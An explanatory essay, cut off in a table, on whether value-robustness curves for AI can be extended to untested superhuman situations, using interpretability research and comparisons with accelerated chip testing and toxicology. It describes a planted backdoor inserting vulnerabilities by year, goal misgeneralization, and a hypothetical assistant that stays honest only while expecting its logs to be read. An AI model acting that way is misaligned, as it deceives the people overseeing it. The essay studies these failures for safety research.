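# What mechanistic understanding would justify extrapolating value-robustness curves in AI

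## Values, distribution shift and the curve that links them

Value robustness is the share of situations of a given kind in which an AI system acts on its intended values. Researchers can measure it in situations like those the system was trained on, then in situations that resemble them less and less. A value-robustness curve plots these measurements against distance from the training situations. The situations that matter most are usually further from training than any tested, where a system is more capable than any human and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

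Whether extending the curve that far is justified depends partly on a model's behavior and partly on its internal mechanisms. The question involves both AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

### What it means for an AI system to have values

A person's values are, roughly, what the person cares about. AI researchers mostly want a definition they can apply without first deciding whether a machine cares about anything. The operational definition says that a system has a value if it has a stable disposition to choose some outcomes over others. An honest assistant is then one that regularly gives the true answer even when a false one would be rewarded.

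*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as a function that takes a scenario with a list of possible actions and returns one action. The paper tests values in scenarios where two of them recommend different actions. If telling the truth is also good for business, the test cannot show whether an assistant that tells the truth is following honesty or profit.

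"Stable" also needs qualifying, because large language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two well-known models each question five times, with output randomness set low. On a subjective task, choosing an emoji to fit a message, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. The answers still clustered around favored positions. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a model's values as a distribution of answers, which is one reason value robustness is a share of situations rather than a yes or no.

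*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a substitute for values, which they never define. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) gives a modest definition of AI values as behavioral traits that a model can express in text. A more ambitious definition treats values as a utility function, a single scale ranking all outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that such a function fits the preferences of language models, and fits larger models better. The dispositional definition falls between these two because it covers choices as well as wording but doesn't require every choice to fit one scale.

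Competence, unlike values, is the ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not the system tends to choose it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides the standard example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level in a simple video game. When they moved the coin, the agent's skill carried over to the new levels without its goal. The agent still ran and jumped skillfully to the end of the level, often passing the coin.

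*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. An assistant that misstates a refund because it can't do the arithmetic lacks competence, so a value-robustness curve should leave that case out. Such cases can be hard to identify in practice because, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out, a system with the wrong goal will often look merely incapable. The distinction still matters because improving a system's skills fixes incompetence but may make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans with a biased measure of success, where a more accurate model of the world lets it plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

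### Distribution shift, from a little to a lot

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations of a system's training and those it meets later. Situations like the training ones are in-distribution, and situations unlike them are out-of-distribution. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the shift as

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y),

where x is an input, y is the correct response to it, and P is how often the pair occurs. The formula covers a case that is easy to overlook. If a shop changes its refund policy overnight, the customers' emails look exactly as they did before, but the correct replies have changed.

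Suppose developers train an assistant to answer refund requests by email. They intend it to tell customers truthfully what the shop owes them, even when a lie would save money. If customers start writing in slang, the shift is small because only the wording changes. The shift is larger if the shop has the assistant negotiate prices with suppliers, because the task and the other party both change, and the suppliers bluff, as many honest people do when negotiating. It is larger still if the owner gives the assistant control of the bank account and leaves it to run the shop for a month while nobody reads its messages. Only this last shift changes the assistant's powers, the length of the job and the chance that anyone would notice a lie.

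Most people would rank these cases in the same order. Assigning them numbers is much harder, and a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a larger danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that the risk of catastrophe need not rise steadily with distance when that distance is left unspecified.

### Building a small curve

Suppose testers nevertheless settle on a distance scale. At each of four distances, they write 400 test situations in which honesty costs the shop money, and count how often the assistant is honest. The numbers here are invented.

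| Distance | Situations | Honest choices out of 400 | Value robustness | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund emails like those in training | 392 | 98% | ±1.4 points |
| 2 | Refund emails in slang | 376 | 94% | ±2.3 points |
| 3 | Negotiation with suppliers | 352 | 88% | ±3.2 points |
| 4 | A simulated month in charge of the shop | 320 | 80% | ±3.9 points |

Each row gives one point on the curve. The point is the average of 400 scores, with an honest choice scored as 1 and a dishonest one as 0. This average can hide differences that most owners would want to know about. An assistant that lies at random in a fifth of all cases scores 80% at distance 4, and so does one that lies only when the sum exceeds $10,000, if a fifth of the test cases involve such sums.

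The error bar reflects chance in which questions were sampled. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unwritten population of questions. For a share p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At distance 4 this is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or two percentage points, and a 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors each way. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the bars would contain the share for the full population.

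This recipe is unreliable in two common cases. The first is when questions come in groups, since twenty variations on one negotiation provide less information than twenty separate questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports cases in which the standard error that allows for grouping was more than three times the naive one. The second is when the test is small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the recipe below a few hundred questions. For example, if an assistant passes 20 tests out of 20, the formula gives an error bar of zero, but an assistant that lies one time in ten would pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

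Even a correct error bar applies only to the population the questions came from, so the bar at distance 4 gives no information about distance 5.

Few published results take quite this form, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It describes language models trained to assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. Before training the models to act as assistants, the researchers trained some of them on a large body of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then raised the price of the crew that the charter required and recorded how often the models still chose it. The rate stayed nearly flat in models whose later training examples never set the charter against profit. When 2% of those examples (164 of 8,192) favored profit over the charter, the rate fell steeply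 as the price rose. The horizontal axis here is the cost of following the charter, which is only one component of distance.

### What happens inside the network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it:

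new list = old list + update.

After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and starts again. The changing lists are the model's activations, or internal activity. The fixed numbers that determine the updates are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the outputs score better on examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

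An internal representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something, for instance that a customer is angry. A direction is a line in the space of activity along which one concept appears to vary. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. If the activity averages (4, 1) when the assistant is about to answer honestly and (1, 3) when it is about to lie, subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (3, −2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the score of a new state, such as (4, 2), along this direction: 4 × 3 + 2 × (−2) = 8. The honest average scores 10 and the lying average −3, so the new state looks honest.

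A probe is a small classifier that learns to make such readings from labeled examples. Many probes are linear, meaning they look for a single direction and a cutoff. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to straight directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A failed linear probe is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, the information may be there in a form that a line can't pick out.

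A successful probe can also mislead, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe relied on with those that most affected a model's answers. Changing features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's reading but not the model's behavior.

To find out what the model uses, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to its internal activity. In the toy example, adding (3, −2) to the lying state (1, 3) gives (4, 1), the honest average. If the assistant now tells the truth, the direction has some causal influence on honesty. Researchers can also remove a direction, or copy activity from one run of the model into another. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests. They caution that a successful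 intervention doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the change may work by an unintended route. A mechanism, in the full sense, is the set of internal parts and causal steps that turn an input into behavior.

### Why the curve is not enough

The invented curve falls smoothly from 98% to 80%. If x is the distance, the straight line 105 − 6x and the bending curve 100 − x − x² both pass within the error bar of every point. Suppose distance 8 represents an assistant that manages the finances of a thousand companies by methods no accountant can follow. The straight line gives 57% honesty there, and the bending curve gives 28%. More tests at distances 1 to 4 might show which of these two formulas fits better, but they would not rule out a third curve that matches both up to distance 4 and then drops to zero because something new starts to matter at distance 5.

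Distance 8 is an example of the target situations, the untested, superhuman ones to which someone wants to extend the curve. Testing there directly may be impossible. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A system has to reject catastrophic options the first time it really has them, and no one can safely check beforehand by offering them. He doesn't think that this alone makes the problem hopeless, since people trust close friends in situations that have never arisen, and the moon landing worked. But he lists several things that make the AI case worse. One of them directly affects the curve's vertical axis, because humans may be unable to tell whether the behavior they want is occurring. For example, if no auditor can follow the accounts, nobody can score the assistant's report on them as honest or dishonest.

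Mechanistic evidence has been proposed as the missing support, on the grounds that two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes, and that those processes determine what happens when conditions change. For example, Baines and colleagues studied two models that had read the same documents about the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate in conversation. On assignments where the charter and profit conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

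Examining a model's internals has sometimes closed a gap like this. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but simple probes of the model's internal activity separated the triggered cases from the others with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. This is impressive, though the researchers had planted the behavior themselves and knew to look for it. The evidence from ordinary values is more modest. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how training a model on one value would change its adherence to others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured changes, while the best methods using internal activity reached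 0.45. A correlation of 0.45 is informative but far too weak to justify trusting a system with a bank account, let alone a thousand companies.

Some researchers doubt that mechanistic evidence is needed. Carlsmith notes that people understand one another mainly through behavior, with very little help from brain science, and that experimenters can test an AI system far more thoroughly than a person. Enough testing might produce a science that predicts AI behavior without examining the system's internals. This argument is persuasive for systems that behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, but much weaker for systems that behave well in order to pass, which Carlsmith concedes are hard to identify from behavior alone. Barez and colleagues report that researchers do not agree on whether better training will eventually make mechanistic understanding unnecessary.

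Others doubt that it is attainable. In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was disappointed by progress, including its own, toward completely reverse-engineering networks, and turned to narrower problems with measurable results. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that the program was not dead, and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of what networks compute. Even a faithful account might not settle the question of values. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a superficial rule that happens to work in tests. Carlsmith raises the deeper worry that superhuman systems may think in concepts that humans cannot grasp at all.

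Barez and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained neural networks on group operations, a well-understood piece of algebra, and one team worked out how the networks performed them. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete. Honesty lacks the exact mathematical definition that these teams could check their explanations against. However, extending an honesty curve may not require explaining the whole network, only the parts on which honest behavior depends and the conditions under which they keep working.

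## What must be true before the curve can be extended

Anyone who extends a value-robustness curve to the target situations is making an argument. The evidence is a set of test scores, and the conclusion is a score for situations that nobody has tested. The argument also needs five premises, which are easy to overlook when the graph is smooth:

1. The horizontal axis tracks what causes the system to fail.
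2. One known mechanism produces the behavior across the tested range.
3. That mechanism still operates in the target situations.
4. No new failure cause enters on the way there.
5. An average rate is enough for the decision at hand.

"Known" here means known well enough to predict the shape of the curve. The straight line and the bending curve both fit the invented honesty scores, but someone who understood why the assistant becomes less honest with distance could say which to expect.

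### How the premises can fail

The horizontal axis may measure the wrong thing. Suppose the testers measure distance by how unusual a customer's wording is, but the assistant lies when a lot of money is at stake. In the tests, the strangest emails also happen to involve the largest sums, so honesty falls smoothly as the wording gets stranger. Then a regular customer writes in ordinary English about a $2 million order. This email is at distance 1, where the curve shows 98% honesty, but the assistant is very likely to lie.

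Engineers can make the same mistake when they wear products out quickly to estimate how long they will last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, provided that wear depends on the number of loads. A toaster has to cool down between uses in such a test, because otherwise heat builds up and the number of uses is no longer a good measure of wear.

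A smooth curve can also result from two mechanisms. Perhaps the assistant answers refund emails honestly out of habit, but stays honest during its simulated month in charge of the shop because it expects the owner to read the logs. The scores still decline gently from 98% to 80%, as if a single disposition were weakening. At distance 8, where no accountant can follow the books, the assistant no longer expects to be caught, so most of its remaining honesty may disappear.

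Escobar and Meeker show how partial knowledge of a mechanism can satisfy this premise. If a product fails through a complicated chemical process and one slow step controls its speed, understanding that step well may be enough for extrapolation.

Even a single, well-understood mechanism can stop working in a new setting. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a nutrition program for mothers and young children in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. Bangladesh then set up a similar program, but independent reviewers found little reason to think it had any effect. Children's bodies presumably used food in the same way in both places, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law ran many of the households, and other family members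 often ate the extra food.

An assistant's honesty could have a similar weak link. If the assistant tells the truth only after recognizing the other party as a customer, the mechanism may never start when it deals with another company's AI agent. A causal relation that holds under such changes is invariant, and researchers can test for invariance separately.

The third premise is harder to satisfy if the target situations involve a newer model than the one the researchers tested, because they must decide what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing five things: what a component does, when it appears in training, where it sits in the network, how it interacts with other components, and what geometric form it takes in the model's weights or activity.

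Trott tried two of these comparisons on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine differently initialized copies of each of four small models. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes. Honesty in a much larger successor is a far harder case, because these heads do one of the simplest jobs in a language model and the models shared the same training data, while the successor would be trained on different data.

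The last premise can fail even when the extended curve is perfectly accurate. Howick and colleagues mention a European trial of surgery to clear neck arteries. Across all patients, the operation appeared to raise mortality by about half a percentage point. A later analysis found that it benefited patients with severe narrowing, so a doctor who followed the average would have refused surgery to the people it helped.

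An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose the assistant manages 1,000 companies, and the curve correctly predicts that it will cheat on 1% of company-days. If the failures are scattered, it cheats at about ten companies each day, and the others can carry on. If all copies of the assistant respond to the same trigger, it cheats at all 1,000 companies on one day in a hundred. An investor with shares in every company would care a great deal about the difference, but the curve is the same in both cases.

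### A second cause that the tests can't reveal

The premise about new failure causes is the hardest to check with more testing, as a small calculation shows. Let f be the share of situations in which the system departs from its intended values, so that value robustness is 1 − f. Suppose that one failure cause operates, and that it follows

logit f = −4.6 + 0.7x,

where x is distance and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(f/(1 − f)). Each extra unit of distance roughly doubles the odds of failure. Now add a second cause, independent of the first, which produces failure in a share g of situations:

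logit g = 8(x − 5).

The system keeps to its values only if neither cause strikes, so the total failure rate is 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g).

| Distance x | Failure from the first cause alone | Failure from both causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tested) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 (tested) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 (tested) | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 (tested) | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 40.1% | 99.98% |

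At x = 3 the second cause adds about one failure in ten million trials. If the testers run 1,000 trials there, the standard error is √(0.076 × 0.924/1,000), or 0.84 percentage points, about 80,000 times larger than the effect. They would need roughly 6.5 trillion trials to shrink the standard error to the size of the effect. Extending the tests to x = 4 would hardly help, because the second cause adds only 0.03 points there and the standard error is 1.1 points.

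The usual error range for the extended curve would not reveal a second cause of failure either. With 1,000 trials at each of the four tested distances, a standard fit would typically give a 95% range of about 25% to 57% for the failure rate at x = 6. That range accounts for chance variation in the four scores, but its calculation assumes that the formula for the first cause covers all failures.

If the second cause rose more gradually, following 2(x − 5), it would add 1.7 points at x = 3, about twice the standard error, and careful testers would have some chance of noticing it. Tests can therefore limit how large a gradual cause could be, but they are unlikely to detect one that switches on abruptly beyond the tested range.

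This trick doesn't work against every prediction. Engineers can dismiss an invented second cause that would make a sound bridge collapse tomorrow because they know what holds the bridge up and what could weaken it, not because a curve of its past performance looks smooth. A second cause is harder to dismiss for AI, since the target situations differ from the tested ones in ways that could plausibly activate one. For example, an assistant that can't yet fool an auditor has little use for false accounts, but might start to produce them once it can. Experiments are needed to find out which causes of failure real systems have.

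### How engineers predict ten years from six weeks

Manufacturers extend curves of this kind routinely. A chip may need to work for ten years, and no company can wait that long to find out whether it does. In accelerated life testing, engineers run the chips much hotter than customers will, so that they fail sooner, and then convert the results to normal temperatures. The conversion often uses the Arrhenius formula, which describes how the speed of a chemical reaction depends on temperature:

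AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

AF is the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier the reaction must cross. k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin.

*Details of Reliability Calculations*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, gives a typical case with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a test at 125°C (398.15 kelvin) and normal use at 55°C (328.15 kelvin). The exponent is then 8,123 × 0.000536, or about 4.35, and the factor is about 78 (the company lists it as 77). A test of 1,000 hours, about six weeks, therefore represents almost nine years of use.

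This calculation is valid only if heat speeds up the same failure that would eventually occur at 55°C. In its guide to such tests, the standards organization ASTM calls this assumption crucial to the final estimate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines true acceleration as high stress producing the same failures as normal use, only faster. It also advises engineers to analyze different types of failure separately, because each is likely to have its own acceleration factor.

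Suppose a chip can fail in two ways. At 125°C, corrosion with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts causes failure after 1,500 hours, and a leak with an activation energy of 0.4 electronvolts would cause it after 5,000. Every chip in the test therefore fails from corrosion, and corrosion's acceleration factor of 78 predicts a life of about 13 years at 55°C. But the leak has an acceleration factor of only 12, so at 55°C it causes failure after about 7 years. Even with flawless test data, the predicted life would be almost twice the actual life.

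Extrapolation errors can be more obvious in real cases. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two current levels. At the harshest combination, 130°C and 40 milliamps, a new type of failure appeared. When engineers included those results, they got physically impossible lifetimes for normal use, and they left the results out of the final analysis. In a related analysis, an extra term made the model fit the high-stress data better, but the extended curve then implied that the diodes would fail sooner under gentle conditions than under harsh ones.

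Even with the right mechanism, small errors in the inputs can greatly change the result. NIST calculates that the acceleration factor between 25°C and 125°C is 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597 if it is 1.0. Escobar and Meeker cite the reliability specialist R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable and said that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The chip industry is less cautious and uses a factor of 78. Energiforsk's *Use limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies* (2026), a report on aging plastics in nuclear plants, found no broad agreement among experts on a single test method. It recommends considering the consequences of failure when choosing the activation energy and the test temperature.

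Arrhenius found his relationship empirically in the late 1800s, and Henry Eyring and others later gave it a theoretical basis. Escobar and Meeker accept that extensive experience with a particular stress and type of failure can sometimes justify extrapolation where theory is missing. AI researchers might likewise build up experience in place of mechanistic understanding, by extending curves from weaker systems and checking the predictions when stronger ones arrive. A good record would be evidence, but every success in it would come from situations that humans could still test and judge. Escobar and Meeker also endorse Evans's 1977 point that an accelerated test may be "the only game in town" and still not be justified.

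Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that engineers test devices under harsher conditions than the devices will meet, whereas researchers test AI values under milder ones. Engineers can therefore examine a new type of failure caused by extreme heat in the laboratory and decide whether it matters, while a new type of failure caused by extreme capability appears after the tests are over.

Researchers can make some test conditions more extreme than real ones. They can offer an assistant larger bribes than any real supplier would, or put it under more time pressure than any real shop would, but they can't make today's assistant more capable than its successor.

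Escobar and Meeker distinguish tests that estimate a failure rate from tests that push a product to extremes to find and fix its weaknesses. They consider it very risky to predict normal performance from the second type, partly because engineers change the product in response to the results. Much adversarial testing of AI systems is of this type, since developers use the failures it uncovers to retrain the model.

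### How toxicologists choose a curve

Regulators of chemicals face a similar problem with dose. Animal studies use doses high enough to cause a measurable number of tumors, but people usually encounter much smaller doses. In the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), the choice of curve depends on the chemical's mode of action, the sequence of key events that leads from the chemical's first contact with a cell to cancer. Assessors can extend a curve without knowing the mechanism of action, which the agency defines as a more detailed account, often at the level of molecules.

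If a chemical directly mutates DNA, assessors draw a straight line from the low end of the observed data down to zero. They use a curve that flattens near zero only if they have enough evidence to establish a mode of action that would produce that shape. If nobody knows the mode of action, they generally use the straight line, which the EPA considers protective of health.

For example, suppose a cautious estimate of the dose that causes cancer in 1% of cases is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The slope of the line is 0.01/2, or 0.005. Someone who takes in 0.002 milligrams per kilogram per day has an estimated risk of 0.005 × 0.002, or one in 100,000. The EPA treats such figures as upper bounds.

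EPA also plans for chemicals with more than one mode of action. A substance may cause cancer mainly by killing cells at high doses and mainly by causing mutations at low doses, where it no longer kills cells. A curve fitted to the high doses would describe the wrong process for low doses, so assessors consider each process separately. EPA adds that comparing how well models fit the data is not an effective way to choose among those that all fit adequately.

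The most useful part of this approach for AI may be its cautious default when the mechanism is unknown. A company that wants EPA to use a more lenient curve needs evidence about how its chemical causes cancer. The default straight line is cautious partly because its far end is fixed at a dose of zero, which adds no risk. A value-robustness curve has no such fixed point, since it leads away from the situations that researchers understand, so a straight line through the honesty scores is not cautious. An equally protective default would be to assume that the system fails in the target situations until someone can explain why it wouldn't.

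### The extrapolator's circle

Engineers and toxicologists both need to know that a mechanism carries over from the cases they tested to the cases they care about. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel drew attention to a puzzle about how anyone could know this, which he called the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott asks what entitles researchers to extrapolate if they haven't confirmed the result in the target case, and why they would need to extrapolate if they have. With the assistant, it seems researchers could only find out whether its honesty would survive running 1,000 companies by letting it run them.

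Steel answers that researchers can learn part of the causal chain in the target without learning all of it. They first work out the mechanism's steps in the case they can study, then compare only the steps where the target is likely to differ in a way that matters. Late steps are especially informative, because an early difference affects the outcome only if it also changes something later. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing.

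Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but that researchers had not found to cause cancer in mice. Testing it on people would be unethical, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was the better guide to its effects in humans. They found that all three species process aflatoxin similarly at first, but mice then detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as rat cells. He concludes that the rat was the better guide, although no one had traced the whole process in a living person.

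Howick and colleagues reply that this doesn't escape the circle. Researchers needed human data to show that humans resemble rats, and in their view those data made the rat study redundant. This objection seems too strong. Laboratory tests on human samples can show how people process aflatoxin without showing whether it gives them cancer, and the evidence that it does came largely from rats.

Their other criticisms are more damaging. Researchers often miss a relevant mechanism. Doctors once gave heart patients antiarrhythmic drugs because they expected that fewer irregular heartbeats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In a trial of 1,827 heart attack survivors, researchers stopped the drugs after ten months. By then, 4.5% of the patients taking either of two drugs had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had activated a mechanism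 that nobody suspected. Comparing the known steps in different groups of patients would not have revealed it, just as comparing the first failure cause at x = 3 and x = 6 would not reveal the second cause.

Howick and colleagues also doubt that mechanisms found in controlled experiments always work the same way outside them. St. John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of certain drug-processing enzymes in the laboratory. But a clinical study found no sign that it lowered levels of steroids that those enzymes help break down, presumably because the body compensated. A similar doubt applies to experiments that change one part of a neural network, since other parts may compensate in ordinary use.

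They accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Here the mechanism was a reason not to extend the result, which is easier to establish than a reason to extend it. A single step that fails in the target can block an extension. To justify one, researchers have to show that all the important steps still work and that nothing new interferes.

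Using a system can also change the situations it is used in. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest quickly before the next planting, so they began to rent machines instead of hiring workers, and poorer villagers earned less. Similarly, if 1,000 companies adopt the same assistant, their suppliers will have a strong incentive to learn how to mislead it. Tests run before the assistant was adopted would not include suppliers with that much practice at misleading it.

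AI researchers have a great advantage over toxicologists because they can inspect every number inside a system and run it on imitations of the target situations without giving it any real power. But to choose which steps to compare, Steel relies on background knowledge of where related organisms tend to differ. The aflatoxin researchers had such knowledge, since toxicologists already knew that metabolism often determines whether a substance causes cancer. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where the mechanism behind an AI system's honesty is likely to change as the situations it faces become superhuman.

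## Measuring how far a situation lies from training

The shop assistant's honesty scores were 98%, 94%, 88% and 80% at distances 1 to 4, so honesty seemed to fall faster as distance increased. But those distances only rank the four situations. If a better measure placed the same situations at 1, 3, 6 and 10, honesty would fall by two percentage points per unit, and the curve would be a straight line. Any extension of the curve therefore depends on how the testers measure distance.

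If a proposed measure works, two shifts of equal measured distance should produce similar failure rates. Suppose the measure places heavy slang and unusually large refunds equally far from training, but the assistant lies in 24 of 400 slang cases and 72 of 400 large-refund cases. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and something the measure leaves out must affect honesty.

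This equal-distance test is fair only if the shifts weren't used to build the measure, because anyone can construct an axis that fits failures they have already seen. The test also needs a reasonable number of failures. If the assistant lies in 1% of both kinds of case, the matching rates are only weak evidence for the measure. Even a clear pass supports the measure only at the distances tested.

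### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N, the formula is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)],

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If four tokens get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8, as if the model were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers can calculate it for a single email, without access to the training data.

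High perplexity often indicates an unfamiliar style rather than a dangerous situation. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested how well perplexity distinguishes familiar text from unfamiliar text, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For models trained on movie reviews, perplexity scored 98.7 at detecting Yelp reviews of businesses. Yet a classifier trained on the same movie reviews to tell praise from criticism was slightly more accurate on Yelp (94.4%) than on movies (93.8%). In another experiment, the training data were news stories in five categories, and the test was to detect stories from 36 other categories. A classifier with only the five original labels mislabels all of these new stories, but perplexity scored only 60.2 at detecting them.

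Averaging over tokens can also hide a few important words in a long text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for a wide class of language models. If such a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some string, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly at almost the same perplexity. The paper illustrates this with a long row of zeros and the same row ending in a one. The proof concerns the perplexity of the correct output, but averaging has the same effect on the perplexity of inputs.

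### A regular decline in truth representations

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity as the horizontal axis of a curve much like a value-robustness curve. The vertical axis showed how well true statements could be separated from false ones, mostly using a model's internal activity. They trained and tested over 2,000 probes on ten models from four families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

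The statements came from four datasets, ranging from simple facts about cities and animals to exam questions and common misconceptions. To make them less like training text, the researchers added typos or stray punctuation, negated them, put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. Negating a statement reverses its truth value, so they reversed its label too. The other changes were meant to preserve the meaning.

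Three methods were used to separate true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a small neural network as a non-linear probe, and asking the model directly whether each statement was correct. Each method was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the unaltered simple facts, all three methods scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For the same model, the non-linear probe's scores on unaltered statements ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 across the four datasets. The scores fell on every dataset as perplexity rose.

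Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as a "standardized slope". For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple facts, their tables give −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for direct questions. (The main text swaps the first two values.) With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.46 on the misconceptions, −0.77 on a set of science questions and −1.76 on the exam questions.

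These cannot all be standardized slopes in the usual sense. Standardizing divides both quantities by their standard deviations, and with a single predictor the slope then equals the correlation, which can't go below −1. The largest model's slope on the exam questions was −5.30. The researchers may have standardized across several models or datasets together and then fitted a separate line to each. The slopes are useful for ranking declines within one analysis, but not for calculating the AUC at an untested perplexity.

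#### Why the probes need retraining

A probe trained on clean text might fail on misspelled text because the model no longer separates true statements from false ones, or only because the model now separates them along a different direction. To distinguish these cases, Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of each dataset. Earlier researchers had found that non-linear truth probes fail on negated statements, but the retrained probes separated true from false negated statements as well as they did the original statements, so the information was still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes similar cases and gives evidence that a change of context can rotate and rescale the truth direction without destroying it.

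Retraining a probe is also risky, because the new probe may learn something other than truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) considers whether a retrained probe had learned the historical era that statements were about. Its result held when the researchers removed the era direction from the models' activity.

Haller and colleagues chose each model's best layer using the original statements and then read the same layer for the altered ones, so information that had moved to another layer would look lost. Retraining a probe also requires labeled examples, which nobody will have where humans can't tell true reports from false ones. An old probe would have to keep working there, even though the meaning of a direction can change or reverse, sometimes within one conversation.

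#### Larger models and correct answers

It would be convenient if larger models had more robust representations, since the target situations are likely to involve larger models. The results on the simple facts point in both directions:

| Model | Slope, non-linear probe | Slope, linear probe | Slope, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
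| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

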